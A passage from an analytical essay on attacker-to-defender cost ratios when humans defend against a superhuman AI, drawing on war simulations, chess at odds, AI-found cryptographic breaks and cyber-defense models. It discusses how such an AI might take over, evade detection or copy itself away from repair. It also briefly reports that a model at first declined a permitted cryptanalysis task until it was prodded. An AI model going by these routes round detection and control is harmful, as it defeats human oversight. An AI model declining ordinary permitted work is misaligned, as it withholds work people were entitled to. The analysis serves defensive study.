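| Poor positions, no warning (as in the real battle) | None | 2 |
| No warning | None | 5 |
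| Poor positions | None | About 2 |
| Neither | None | Almost 50 |
| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Poor positions, no warning | Strung-out formation | More than 25 |

The second and third rows are the most worrying for a defender. Correcting one of the two mistakes achieved almost nothing, but when both were corrected, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles. The value of a correction also depended on the attacker's weapons, so no single number for American skill fits all of these rows. Warning the Iraqi crews made no difference against Americans with thermal sights, but against Americans without them it raised American losses from 16 to 39.

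Biddle concluded that technology widens the gap in real power between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little between equally skilled ones. If he is right, the cost ratio could miss this effect, because the optimality assumption treats all opponents as equally skilled. New weapons could make fights between unequal opponents far more lopsided while leaving the ratio almost unchanged.

Biddle took some comfort from this, since a skilled army is largely protected from an enemy's better weapons. Human defenders could take less comfort from it if they faced a superhuman attacker. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), a reply to his critics, he explains that the simulated Iraqis without mistakes fought as well as American troops would have, which was good enough against American troops. An AI that is better than any human army would probably see mistakes in the way American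 troops fight, and its weapons would make those mistakes more damaging.

The critics disagreed with him about the Gulf War. Daryl Press argued that the coalition's skill and its technology were each enough to win decisively. At the Burqan oil field, Marines with older equipment beat back an Iraqi attack without losses, and Press took this as evidence that skill was sufficient. He thought American tanks at Wadi al Batin were so well armored that Iraqi skill hardly mattered. Thomas Keaney gave most of the credit to air power, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts gave it to the coalition's better picture of the battlefield.

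Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi T-72s scored between four and eleven hits at point-blank range but still destroyed four M1A1s. He also pointed out that Press was trying to explain a one-sided victory, while he himself was trying to explain the lowest loss rate in the history of mechanized attack.

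Both could be right about the cost ratio, because Y depends on what counts as success. Either advantage might have been enough to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, but the coalition probably needed both to do so with fewer than 300 deaths. By that stricter standard, a more competent Iraqi defense would have made Y much higher. A simulation of one battle on flat desert isn't enough to establish how general the interaction is, though mistakes would probably matter elsewhere too.

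Biddle has since applied the argument to Ukraine. According to SIWPS, a war studies institute at Columbia University, he holds that both sides adapted their methods in ways that greatly reduced the effect of new equipment. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, Biddle (2023) saw the changes there as evolution, not revolution. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, disagrees. His *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026) presents the war as a revolution that is changing military doctrine. The war has changed a great deal since 2023, especially in the use of drones, so Biddle's article can't settle the question.

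### Chess at material odds

Analysts can rarely measure skill separately from resources in war, but they can in chess, because players have ratings and the stronger player can start with fewer pieces, which is called giving odds. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent of the available points. FIDE, the international chess federation, rates a typical master at about 2200 and a strong grandmaster at 2600 or more. The best chess programs are rated above 3500, but that figure comes mainly from games against other programs, so it isn't strictly comparable with human ratings.

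An amateur with an estimated rating of 1100 played the program Stockfish with some of its pieces removed and described the results in *When do brains beat brawn in chess*. The amateur won nine games out of ten when Stockfish had no queen, and they were about even when it was missing two bishops. When it was missing a rook, the amateur needed roughly 50 games to win one. The amateur wrote the post in response to the AI safety researcher Robert Miles, who had compared fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster and thought the details of such a fight were not worth discussing. Those details matter a good deal if an extra queen is enough for the weaker player to win.

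But Stockfish wasn't designed to play without a queen. It in effect makes the optimality assumption, since it searches for the best move against an opponent who will also play the best moves. In a position that bad, no move is good against such an opponent. A program designed to play against opponents who make mistakes can do much better by keeping the position complicated until the opponent makes one.

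The open-source program Leela Chess Zero now has versions made for this, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers. The table shows their results against strong human players. "3+2" means that each player starts with three minutes and gains two seconds per move. The percentage is Leela's share of the points.

| What Leela gives up | Opponent | Time control | Score (Leela first) | Leela's share |
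|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | 14–2 | 88% |
| Knight | Awonder Liang (2687) | Mostly 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 | 68% |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin (2473) | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 | 44% |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 | 68% |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 (average 2714) | Mostly 3+2 | 44.5–14.5 | 75% |
| Rook | Players in Jerusalem (average 2166) | 90+30 | 22–9 | 71% |
| Queen, for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong (over 2700 in blitz) | 3+1 | 14–20 | 41% |

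Kaufman reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, expected the larger handicap to help him more than it did. Liang lost six games at 3+2 and none at slower time controls, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The queen-for-knight result is from *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), in which Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 games. Xiong won the money. None of the other grandmasters or international masters who tried came out ahead, and most weren't close.

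Leela won 18 of 31 games in Jerusalem, drew 8 and lost 5, despite starting without a rook and playing at blitz speed in up to 12 games at once. The starting position is almost certainly lost against perfect play, so an analyst who took the optimality assumption literally would have predicted that Leela would lose every game. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that nobody beat it with an accuracy score below 97 percent. Its wins mostly came from complications that masters can usually see through given enough time. Similarly, in Biddle's account of the Gulf War, the defenders needed to make almost no errors.

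These results show roughly how much material offsets a gap in skill. From the Jerusalem games, Kaufman estimates that at classical time controls, rook odds give a player rated about 2400 an even match, and knight odds do the same for one rated about 2600. Without odds, a 2400 player could expect perhaps one point in several hundred games against a program rated 3500, so a rook offsets a gap of about 1,100 points. Kaufman values a rook at roughly one pawn more than a knight in the starting position, so at this level an extra pawn's worth of material offsets about 200 rating points.

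Thinking time was worth more than that. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz and 2321 in classical games, a difference of almost 600 points. Leela moved quickly in both, so the difference comes mainly from the humans' extra time to think, which a count of the pieces would leave out.

The exchange rate also moved quickly. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* reports that an early version that gave a queen for a knight was rated around 2250 in rapid games on the site. By March 2026 its successor was performing at about 2860 in blitz. The two figures come from different rating lists, but most of the gain is probably real. Although the rules and pieces had not changed, anyone who relied on the early exchange rate would soon have greatly overestimated the value of an extra queen.

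A defender who only wants to survive can also count draws as successes. By that standard, the players in Jerusalem succeeded in 13 of 31 games, and Benjamin in seven of eight. An extra knight and plenty of time were nearly always enough for Benjamin to avoid defeat, though not to win most of his games.

None of these numbers carries over to a conflict between humans and an AI, because chess is a closed game in which both sides see the whole board and neither can invent pieces, hide them, or persuade the opponent's pieces to change sides. The amateur acknowledges that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favor the more intelligent side, and that humans would need far more than the 30 percent advantage in material that an extra queen gives. But the amateur also argues that humans' real material advantage could be far larger than that. An AI caught early might face every army in the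 world while still depending on humans for electricity, and its intelligence would be of little use once a missile was on its way to its servers.

Chess also allows more practice than a real attack would. Leela's odds-giving versions had played more than a million games by December 2025, and a chess program can play any number of games against itself under exactly the rules it will face. An AI could rehearse parts of an attack that way, such as breaking into a copy of a company's software, but it could not fight repeated wars against humanity to learn which mistakes people make. The human players learned from repetition too, including Xiong, who lost more games than he won on his first day.

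## When the defender cannot list the attacker's options

A defender in a war can't list every move open to the opponent, and some people conclude that a cost ratio makes no sense against a superhuman AI that will use methods nobody has thought of. That could mean that the ratio doesn't exist, which would leave the defender nothing to improve, or that it exists but the defender can't know it. In the second case, the defender can still raise the ratio and can sometimes prove that it lies above or below a certain value.

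If c(m) is the cost of a method m, then the attacker's minimum cost is

Y = the smallest c(m), over every method m that would succeed

The defender knows only some of these methods. If a known method costs $3 million, the attacker's cost, Y, is at most $3 million, because the attacker could use that method. A minimum for Y is much harder to establish, because the defender has to rule out every cheaper method, including those nobody has imagined. That takes a proof or a physical limit, since no list of known attacks can rule out unknown ones.

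The cheapest method exists whether or not anyone knows it, just as a maze has a shortest route before anyone has walked it. But the ratio depends on what counts as a method. If dialing the right numbers on the first try counted, every combination lock would have a ratio near zero. The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway discussed a version of this problem in 2006. A hash function condenses any file into a short fingerprint, so some pairs of files must share one. A very short program that prints such a pair therefore exists, but for a good hash function nobody knows how to write it.

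Including the cost of finding the method in Y avoids this problem. Y then depends on the attacker, because a better researcher can find the same method for less money. Each attacker therefore has its own ratio, even if nobody can calculate it.

### Why codes should be expensive to break

Cryptography is a good test because designers publish an estimate of Y and invite everyone to disprove it. They want the attacker's cost to grow exponentially while their own stays small, as happens when the attacker has to guess a secret key.

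Public-key schemes, which let strangers exchange secrets or check signatures without first sharing a key, get the same imbalance from a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse. Many of the newer ones use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The key's owner knows a set of short steps that generates the grid. Everyone else gets a set of long steps that generates the same grid, and an attacker has to work out the short ones from those.

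By a common estimate, this takes about 2^(0.292β) operations, where β is the number of dimensions the attacker has to search at once. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) uses the same estimate. Adding ten dimensions multiplies the attacker's work by about 7.6 but makes the owner's arithmetic only slightly longer.

The estimate of how much computation it takes to break a key is based on the best known method, and nobody has proved that there isn't a faster one. The estimate is therefore an upper bound on the computation an attacker needs, but designers have to choose key sizes as if it were a lower bound.

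### HAWK

HAWK is a lattice scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message came from the holder of a key. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice about organizing the project.

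The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Van Gent and Pulles had proved that anyone who could find such a symmetry could use it to recover the key, but they left open whether anyone could find one. Previous attacks on this kind of problem had all relied on complex conjugation, one of three basic symmetries of the number system that HAWK uses, but Mythos Preview used another. This let it build, from public information alone, a lattice with half as many dimensions, in which the hidden symmetry is one of the shortest vectors. One of the AI agents on the project had rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

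*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The attack combined well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. The reviewers could have listed every one of those tools and still been wrong about Y. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on July 29, the day after Anthropic published the result.

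Halving the exponent reduces the number of operations the attacker needs to its square root. In an idealized scheme, a key of k bits takes 2^k operations to break, and the defender's work is proportional to k, starting at about a million operations (2^20) for 64 bits.

| Key length | Defender's operations | Cost ratio before | Cost ratio after the exponent halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 2^20 | 2^44 | 2^12 |
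| 128 bits | 2^21 | 2^107 | 2^43 |
| 256 bits | 2^22 | 2^234 | 2^106 |

At 128 bits, the discovery cuts the attacker's work by a factor of 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. The ratio is still about 9 trillion, but the key is no longer safe, because the defender has used only two million operations and a well-funded attacker can perform 9 trillion times that many. The defender can then double the key to 256 bits, which only doubles the defender's work and brings the ratio back to 2^106, almost where it started.

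HAWK couldn't use this remedy, because doubling its keys would have removed most of the efficiency that was its main attraction. For encryption, a longer key also doesn't stop an attacker from reading recorded messages that were encrypted with the old one.

"Halved" is also only approximately right. Anthropic estimates that breaking HAWK-256, a small version the designers offered as a challenge, takes 2^38 operations instead of 2^64, and the attack recovered real keys in a few hours on one server. For the versions meant for use, Straznickas and Weis show that the work required falls from 2^150 to at most 2^108 and from 2^288 to at most 2^182, so the exponents fall by 28 and 37 percent. Their rougher estimates of the work required in practice are 2^81 and 2^147, which are much closer to half. All of these figures are still upper bounds. Straznickas and Weis tried to halve the number of dimensions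 again and couldn't, but they left open whether someone else could.

Y also includes the $100,000 spent on research. Suppose the new attack recovers one HAWK-256 key for $20 of server time. The old attack would have cost 67 million times as much, or about $1.3 billion. With research included, the first key costs $100,020 and each later one costs $20. The same research would not have let the attacker recover a full-sized key, because that attack takes 2^108 operations, which nobody can afford to run.

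### Ceilings that hardly moved

Anthropic spent about as much on AES, the most widely used cipher, and got much less. At first the model didn't attempt the problem, replying that there was nothing easy to find in such a well-studied cipher. After a researcher prodded it, it sped up the best attack on a weakened version, with 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack doesn't work on the full cipher, and even on the weakened version it needs 2^89 operations and the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages.

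Green's explanation is that designers make ciphers like AES messy on purpose, while public-key schemes need neat mathematical structure, which gives an attacker something to exploit. He also thinks too few people have studied the public-key problems for anyone to be sure no good attacks remain.

In November 2026, Anthropic announced a quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems of the kind behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two current US cryptographic standards. The computation it needs grows far more slowly with the size of the problem than in any earlier attack, but at the sizes people use, it is much worse than the attacks already known. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of 21 cryptographers, estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of these standards.

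*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the speedup appears only when a parameter called the degree is extremely large, and the standards fix it at 256, 512 or 1,024. ML-KEM and ML-DSA get stronger by adding more components of degree 256, so larger versions don't give the new attack the high degree it needs. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that Anthropic tried and failed to turn it into a practical attack on deployed schemes. The ceiling for keys in use therefore hasn't changed, although CIRG expects someone to improve the attack.

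Researchers had also treated some conjectures as lower bounds on the number of steps a problem takes to solve. One was the exponential time hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. The hypothesis was that every method of solving this problem takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Many other results about the difficulty of problems depended on it.

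OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) with an AI proof in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new bound, in which the exponent grows like n log log n / √(log n), more slowly than n. A simpler refutation followed within about a month (Cook, *An elementary refutation of ETH*, 2026).

This had no immediate effect on anyone's costs. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Others have since used the refutation to attack structured lattices slightly faster in theory. A defender who had treated the hypothesis as a floor on the attacker's costs would have been wrong for 27 years but would have lost nothing as a result.

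### Floors that come from proofs

The one-time pad is a cipher that guarantees a minimum level of security whatever method the attacker uses. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message. The sender adds the key to the message letter by letter, the receiver subtracts it, and both then destroy the key.

Suppose an attacker intercepts a six-letter message encrypted with a one-time pad. The attacker can easily try all of the roughly 309 million possible keys. Every six-letter string, including "attack" and "defend", appears exactly once, and since all the keys were equally likely, the attacker can't tell from the intercepted text which string is right. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this holds for messages of any length. More computing power or intelligence doesn't help, because the intercepted text contains no information about the message except its length. For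 an attacker who has only that text, no budget is enough, and the cost ratio has no finite value.

The proof assumes that the key is random, that it stays secret and that nobody uses it twice. During the Second World War, the Soviet Union printed some pages of its pads more than once, and American and British codebreakers eventually read parts of about 3,000 messages. An attacker can also bribe a clerk, steal the pad from the courier or hide a microphone in the room where someone reads the message aloud. If the cheapest of these costs $200,000, then Y for learning the secret is at most $200,000, even though the cost of breaking the cipher is infinite. The pad is still useful because it stops the attacker from learning the secret by breaking the cipher.

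Physics can also set a floor, though again only for a particular method. An ordinary computer must use at least a certain amount of energy each time it erases a bit. At room temperature, counting through all the keys of a 256-bit cipher would take more energy than the Sun gives off in 10^22 years. A quantum computer could search them in about 2^128 steps instead of 2^256, and mathematicians have proved that quantum guessing can't do better. The floor for guessing is therefore very solid, but it doesn't cover attacks that exploit flaws in the cipher.

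Formal verification applies the same idea to software. Programmers write a precise specification of what a program should do, and a computer checks a proof that the code meets it. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which an Australian team verified in 2009. The proof covered about 9,000 lines of code and took around 20 person-years. It rules out whole classes of bugs, including ones nobody thought to look for, which no amount of ordinary testing can do.

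But the proof assumes that the hardware behaves as the manual describes. In 2018, researchers revealed that most modern processors leak secrets through small differences in timing, which the original proof did not cover. An attacker might also exploit a mistake in the specification, since a program can perfectly meet a bad specification. Green has a similar worry about machine-checked mathematics, where much depends on the wording of the theorem. Szeider checked the formal version of OpenAI's refutation and found that the statement was correct, but its bound was weaker than the paper's.

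A superhuman attacker would probably look for a way around a proof before trying to break it. The minimum attack cost that the defender can guarantee is only as high as the cost of the cheapest route the proof doesn't cover, and some uncovered routes target people.

### Methods nobody can name

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that humans would lose to a superhuman AI and that nobody can predict how. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare humanity to the Aztecs watching the first Spanish ships arrive. An Aztec soldier might have expected better bows, but would hardly have predicted a stick that kills whoever it points at. They argue that it can be easier to predict who will win than how. A beginner can be sure of losing an even game to a top chess program without being able to predict its moves. They expect the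 worst surprises where people understand the rules least, as with the human brain.

Yudkowsky has long argued that some methods would be hard to recognize even after seeing them. A medieval craftsman with complete plans for an air conditioner might be able to build it, but he wouldn't expect cold air to come out, because he wouldn't know that a gas cools when it expands. Abram Demski took a similar view of unforeseen methods in his reply to Buterin's plan for biological defenses.

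The attack on HAWK gives this argument some support, though it wasn't beyond human understanding. People could follow it once they saw it, and all of its parts were in the literature. The attack shows that a fairly modest advantage in persistence can lower an upper bound that experts had trusted. An attacker far more capable than Mythos Preview would presumably find more.

Other writers emphasize limits that intelligence doesn't remove. The simplest examples are games whose best play is already known. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A player who follows their solution can't lose to any opponent, however intelligent. As with the one-time pad, this is true only within the rules, and a superhuman opponent could break them by tampering with the player's copy of the solution.

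Chaotic systems limit the attacker in another way. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts in 2023, used the example of pinball, where a tiny error in the ball's position grows with every bounce. If the error grows fivefold each time, an AI that measures the ball a million times more precisely can predict fewer than nine extra bounces. The precision the attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of bounces, much as the work of breaking a good cipher grows with the length of its key, and better reasoning cannot make up for imprecise measurements.

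This rules out plans that depend on knowing the exact weather in two months. But an attacker can choose plans that don't need a precise forecast. An attacker who releases a pathogen, for example, doesn't have to know who will infect whom. An attacker can also keep correcting as it goes, as a pinball player does with the flippers.

The need for experiments is probably the more important limit. Thinking can narrow down the possible designs for a new pathogen, but somebody still has to test how they behave in living tissue, and cells take time to grow. If a human program needs 1,000 experiments at $1 million each and an AI chooses them so well that it needs only 50, it still has to spend $50 million and obtain a laboratory. Yudkowsky thinks people greatly overestimate how much data a superintelligence would need, and once wrote that it could come up with general relativity as a hypothesis after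 seeing three frames of video of a falling apple. An AI with the right hypothesis would still need experiments to rule out the others, but it would need fewer of them.

HAWK provides little evidence about this disagreement. An AI can do all the work of breaking a signature scheme on a computer, and can check whether it has succeeded by trying the attack on a test key. Few attacks on the physical world can be developed and tested this way.

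### Near zero, or only uncertain?

The attacker's best move may be expensive even if the defender can't name it. Suppose a defender has put all its resources into defense, and every known attack costs at least 30 times as much as that defense. Allowing for methods it can't name, the defender thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the ratio really is 30, a 30 percent chance that it is 1, and a 10 percent chance that it is 0.01.

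| Attacker's resources, as a multiple of the defender's | Chance that the attacker can win, with these estimates | Chance if the ratio is near zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 40% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

Defending against known attacks is useless if the ratio is near zero, but it can still help if the ratio is only uncertain. Making the known attacks ten times as expensive would raise the ratio from 30 to 300 in the 60 percent case, which would cut the largest attacker's chance of winning from 100 percent to 40 percent. The smaller attackers' chances wouldn't change, because they could only win by a method the defender hasn't thought of.

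To conclude that the ratio is near zero because we cannot name the attacker's move, we also need a premise about how many unknown methods there are and how likely each is to be cheap. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of being cheap enough, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is cheap enough is then about 10 percent with ten unknown methods and about 95 percent with 300. This is the strongest argument for Yudkowsky and Soares's view, because the real world has a great many routes of attack.

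But the methods may not be independent. If all 300 require the AI to build something physical without anyone noticing, and there is only a 20 percent chance that it can, the overall chance falls to 19 percent. A defender who can't list the methods can still try to identify and guard what most of them would need, such as electricity, laboratories or access to a particular network, though attacks through persuasion might need none of these.

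Past searches for attacks also provide evidence, which is stronger the harder and better people looked. AES has withstood 25 years of public study, so a cheap attack on it is less likely than one on a scheme with two years of review. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent, which anyone would need to know to make such estimates. But the searchers so far have been people and AIs well short of superhuman, and their failures are weak evidence about what a much better mind would find, so the 10 percent in the example could reasonably be 1 percent or 50 percent.

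Some defenses work even when the defender doesn't know what the attack will be. CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break all of them. If two schemes each have a 10 percent chance of containing an unknown flaw that is cheap to exploit, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both do is 1 percent. A superhuman attacker that can break one is more likely than usual to be able to break the other, so the true figure is probably between 1 and 10 percent.

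## What AI cyberattack and defense show about the ratio

Hardly anyone has measured a cost ratio in a real conflict. The closest attempts are in cyber conflict, where both sides spend mostly on skilled labor. Since 2025, researchers have been modeling and measuring what happens when AI does part of that labor, but the most closely studied case is older and involved no AI.

### What Stuxnet cost

Stuxnet, a worm designed by the United States and Israel, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant and became public in 2010. Slayton (2017) estimates in *Author's Response to Article Review 83* that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. That puts the ratio of attacker to defender costs at around 10, which contradicts the common view that cyberspace favors attackers.

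Figures this rough would fit any ratio from just over 1 to nearly 100. The cost ratio also requires the least that the attackers could have spent to succeed, but Slayton could only estimate what they did spend. It also isn't clear that they succeeded. Her policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, puts the delay to Iran's nuclear program at under three months. If success meant ending the program, Y was higher than what the attackers spent.

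Gathering intelligence cost the most. To sabotage the centrifuges covertly, the attackers had to know how the plant's engineers ran them, and engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down. Collecting it takes spies on the ground. AI could make the programming much cheaper, but it would probably save less on the spying, at least until it could recruit people or work out the missing details itself.

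Malone (2012), in *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, reached the opposite result. Using a model that adds up hardware, software and staff costs, Malone estimated that the defender spent seven dollars for every dollar the attacker spent on Stuxnet, a ratio of 0.14, or about a seventieth of Slayton's. The two estimates probably count different spending, and nobody has settled which spending belongs in X.

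Slayton defines the balance as value minus cost for the attacker, compared with value minus cost for the defender, because she thinks it is wrong to compare costs alone. She estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year. On that valuation, a three-month delay was worth up to $2.5 billion to the attackers, so paying $300 million for it made sense, and would have even at five times the price. The cost ratio helps to show whether an attacker has the resources to win, but whether it would want to spend them depends on how much it values winning. A superhuman AI that expected to gain control of the world would be willing to spend almost everything it had.

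She also includes skill in the balance, while Glaser and Kaufmann leave it out. She argues that information technology is inseparable from the skill needed to create and use it, and that a more skilled side can do the same job with fewer resources.

Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objected that Stuxnet was probably an outlier and suggested that wargames could help show how likely an operation is to succeed. Slayton replied that she had asked an organizer of the US National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took. The organizers didn't keep count, because recording attempts would have distracted the attackers, and they thought the exercise was too artificial to provide good data. Lynn-Jones's imagined exercise in California might have had the same problems.

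### Many attempts against many layers

If AI makes attacks cheap, an attacker can try far more of them. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) worked out how much the extra attempts help the attacker. Ordinary worms repeat the same attack, so a defense that stops it once will usually stop it every time, but an AI attacker could make each attempt different.

Suppose a network has L layers of defense, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions. Each attempt has a chance p of getting past each layer, independently of the other layers and the other attempts. If the attacker makes n attempts, then

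expected successes = n × p^L

Here are the results when p is 0.1.

| Attempts | Layers | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | 0.001 |

Suppose an attempt costs $10, and each layer of defense costs $100,000 and independently stops 90% of the attempts that reach it. An attacker facing six layers must spend $10 million to expect one success, about 17 times what the defender spends. With nine layers the attacker must spend $10 billion, about 11,000 times what the defender spends. Three more layers therefore offset a thousandfold rise in attempts. As with lengthening an encryption key, each added layer increases the defender's cost by a fixed amount but multiplies the attacker's.

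Extra layers are much less effective against a more skilled attacker, who raises p, than against a richer one, who makes more attempts. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, a million attempts against nine layers succeed about 2,000 times. The defender would need 30 layers to bring the expected number of successes back to 0.001, and Lohn notes that each new layer tends to slow people's work or annoy them.

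The calculation also depends on the layers failing independently. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 finds a weakness that opens all of them, such as a password that works everywhere. About 100 in a million attempts will then succeed, whether there are nine layers or ninety. Suppliers can create the same problem for many organizations at once. *The Adversarial Discount* gives the example of the SolarWinds attack, in which attackers compromised one supplier and through it gained a way into its customers' systems.

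Attackers who learn change the result even more. In Lohn's extreme case, each layer stops the first attempt, but the attacker knows how to beat it from then on. Getting past L layers takes only 2L attempts, or 18 for nine layers instead of a billion. In a milder version, the attacker needs many attempts to get past each layer once, but can then get past it every time.

Against such an attacker, every layer eventually fails, so the defender has to notice the attack before the last one does. Lohn gives an example with 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and defenders who notice 5 percent of attempts. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that any of them gets through all 15 layers is under 5 percent. Doubling any one of the number of layers, the attempts per layer or the detection rate would cut that chance to roughly one in 100 million, while doubling the number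 of attackers would only raise it to about 9 percent.

These figures are reassuring about large numbers of ordinary attackers, but much less so about a single attacker who is stealthier or learns faster. The table applies Lohn's formula to one attacker facing the same 15 layers.

| Share of attempts that defenders notice | Failed or exploratory attempts the attacker needs | Chance of getting through unnoticed |
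|---|---|---|
| 5% | 285 | 1 in 2 million |
| 0.5% | 285 | 24% |
| 5% | 30 | 21% |
| 0.5% | 30 | 86% |

Lohn assumes that defenders who catch an attacker can see which layers it broke and repair them all. He also counts every attempt as a chance to catch it. An AI that practiced on its own copy of the software would give the defenders fewer chances.

Speed works in a similar way. Suppose each layer only delays an intruder, and defenders take as long on average to notice the intruder as the intruder takes to get past one layer. The intruder then has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting past ten layers unnoticed. If both sides become ten times as fast, the chance per attempt stays the same, although the intruder can make more attempts in a day. If only the intruder becomes ten times as fast, the chance per attempt rises to 37 percent.

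Defenders can sometimes slow the attacker down instead of keeping up with it. They can require a person to approve risky actions, lock accounts after failed logins, or limit how fast data can leave the network. Lohn points out that some steps are hard to speed up anyway, since files can't move faster than the network carries them.

### When both sides respond to each other

Lohn's attackers and defenders don't decide how much to invest, but in the model from *The Adversarial Discount*, published in May 2026, both sides choose how much AI to buy. The attacker's AI makes attacks more potent and also makes each unit of the defender's AI less effective. The effect on the defender's AI is zero if the defender has none.

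In the following example, an attacker without AI breaks into an undefended system half the time. Giving the attacker AI doubles the potency of its attacks and halves the effect of each unit of defensive AI.

| Units of defensive AI | Chance of a breach without the attacker's AI | Chance with it | Gain to the attacker, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 1 | 33% | 57% | 24 |
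| 4 | 17% | 40% | 23 |
| 19 | 5% | 16% | 11 |

More defense always lowers the chance of a breach, but a small amount increases the attacker's incentive to buy AI, and only a large amount reduces that incentive. If the attacker's investment doesn't weaken the defense too quickly, there is at most one equilibrium. Both sides may still spend heavily there.

The model's main result is that defensive AI becomes less effective when a defender must divide its attention among many systems. Suppose that, with one system, a unit of defensive AI lowers the risk twice as much as a unit of attacking AI raises it. If the defender has ten systems and the same capacity to examine warnings, each system gets a tenth of the attention, and defensive AI becomes only a fifth as effective as attacking AI. If every warning on one system also helps protect the other nine, the defender regains its twofold advantage.

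This result depends on the attack leaving traces in several places. An attacker that knows the defender is comparing warnings could choose a simpler attack on one system. *The Adversarial Discount* acknowledges that when the prize is large enough, better sharing of warnings will redirect an attacker but won't make it give up. A superhuman attacker would presumably respond the same way.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, from October 2026, addresses when a defense is good enough to make an attack not worth trying. It concerns attacks on AI systems themselves, such as assistants that read documents and use other software. The defender first chooses how fast it searches for flaws, m, and how fast it repairs a system after a break-in, μ. The attacker sees these choices and decides how hard to search. It stays away if

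m × μ ≥ v × r / c

where v is what it gains for each unit of time that a break-in lasts, r is how quickly a unit of effort finds flaws, and c is what that effort costs.

In the paper's illustrative example, v is 4 and the other two are 1, so the product of the defender's search and repair rates must reach 4 to deter the attacker. If both rates are 1, the attacker tries and succeeds half the time. Suppose raising the search rate by one costs 0.6 and raising the repair rate by one costs 1.2. Deterring the attacker then costs at least about 1.6. If the attacker becomes 1,000 times as productive, the product must reach 4,000, so both rates must be about 32 times as high, and deterrence costs about 105. A break-in costs the defender only about 8 on average, so the defender would do better to put up with the attacks.

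A defender whose survival was at stake would pay much more than that. But the model measures harm by how long a break-in lasts, and fast repair does little against an AI that can copy itself elsewhere in a minute. The formula also assumes the attacker weighs gains against costs, which could be true of a superhuman AI if it had better uses for its computers.

The same paper proves that a defender will eventually close every route of attack if the number of routes is finite, repairs last, and each remaining route keeps some minimum chance of turning up in the defender's tests. Repairs that stop a whole family of attacks make this far quicker. Suppose there are 100 attacks in 10 equal families, and each test turns up one of the 100 at random. Fixing the attacks one at a time takes 519 tests on average, while fixing a whole family at a time takes 29. The testing condition could fail against a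 superhuman attacker, because some of its attacks might have no chance of turning up in tests designed by humans or weaker AIs.

### Organizations that defend themselves late

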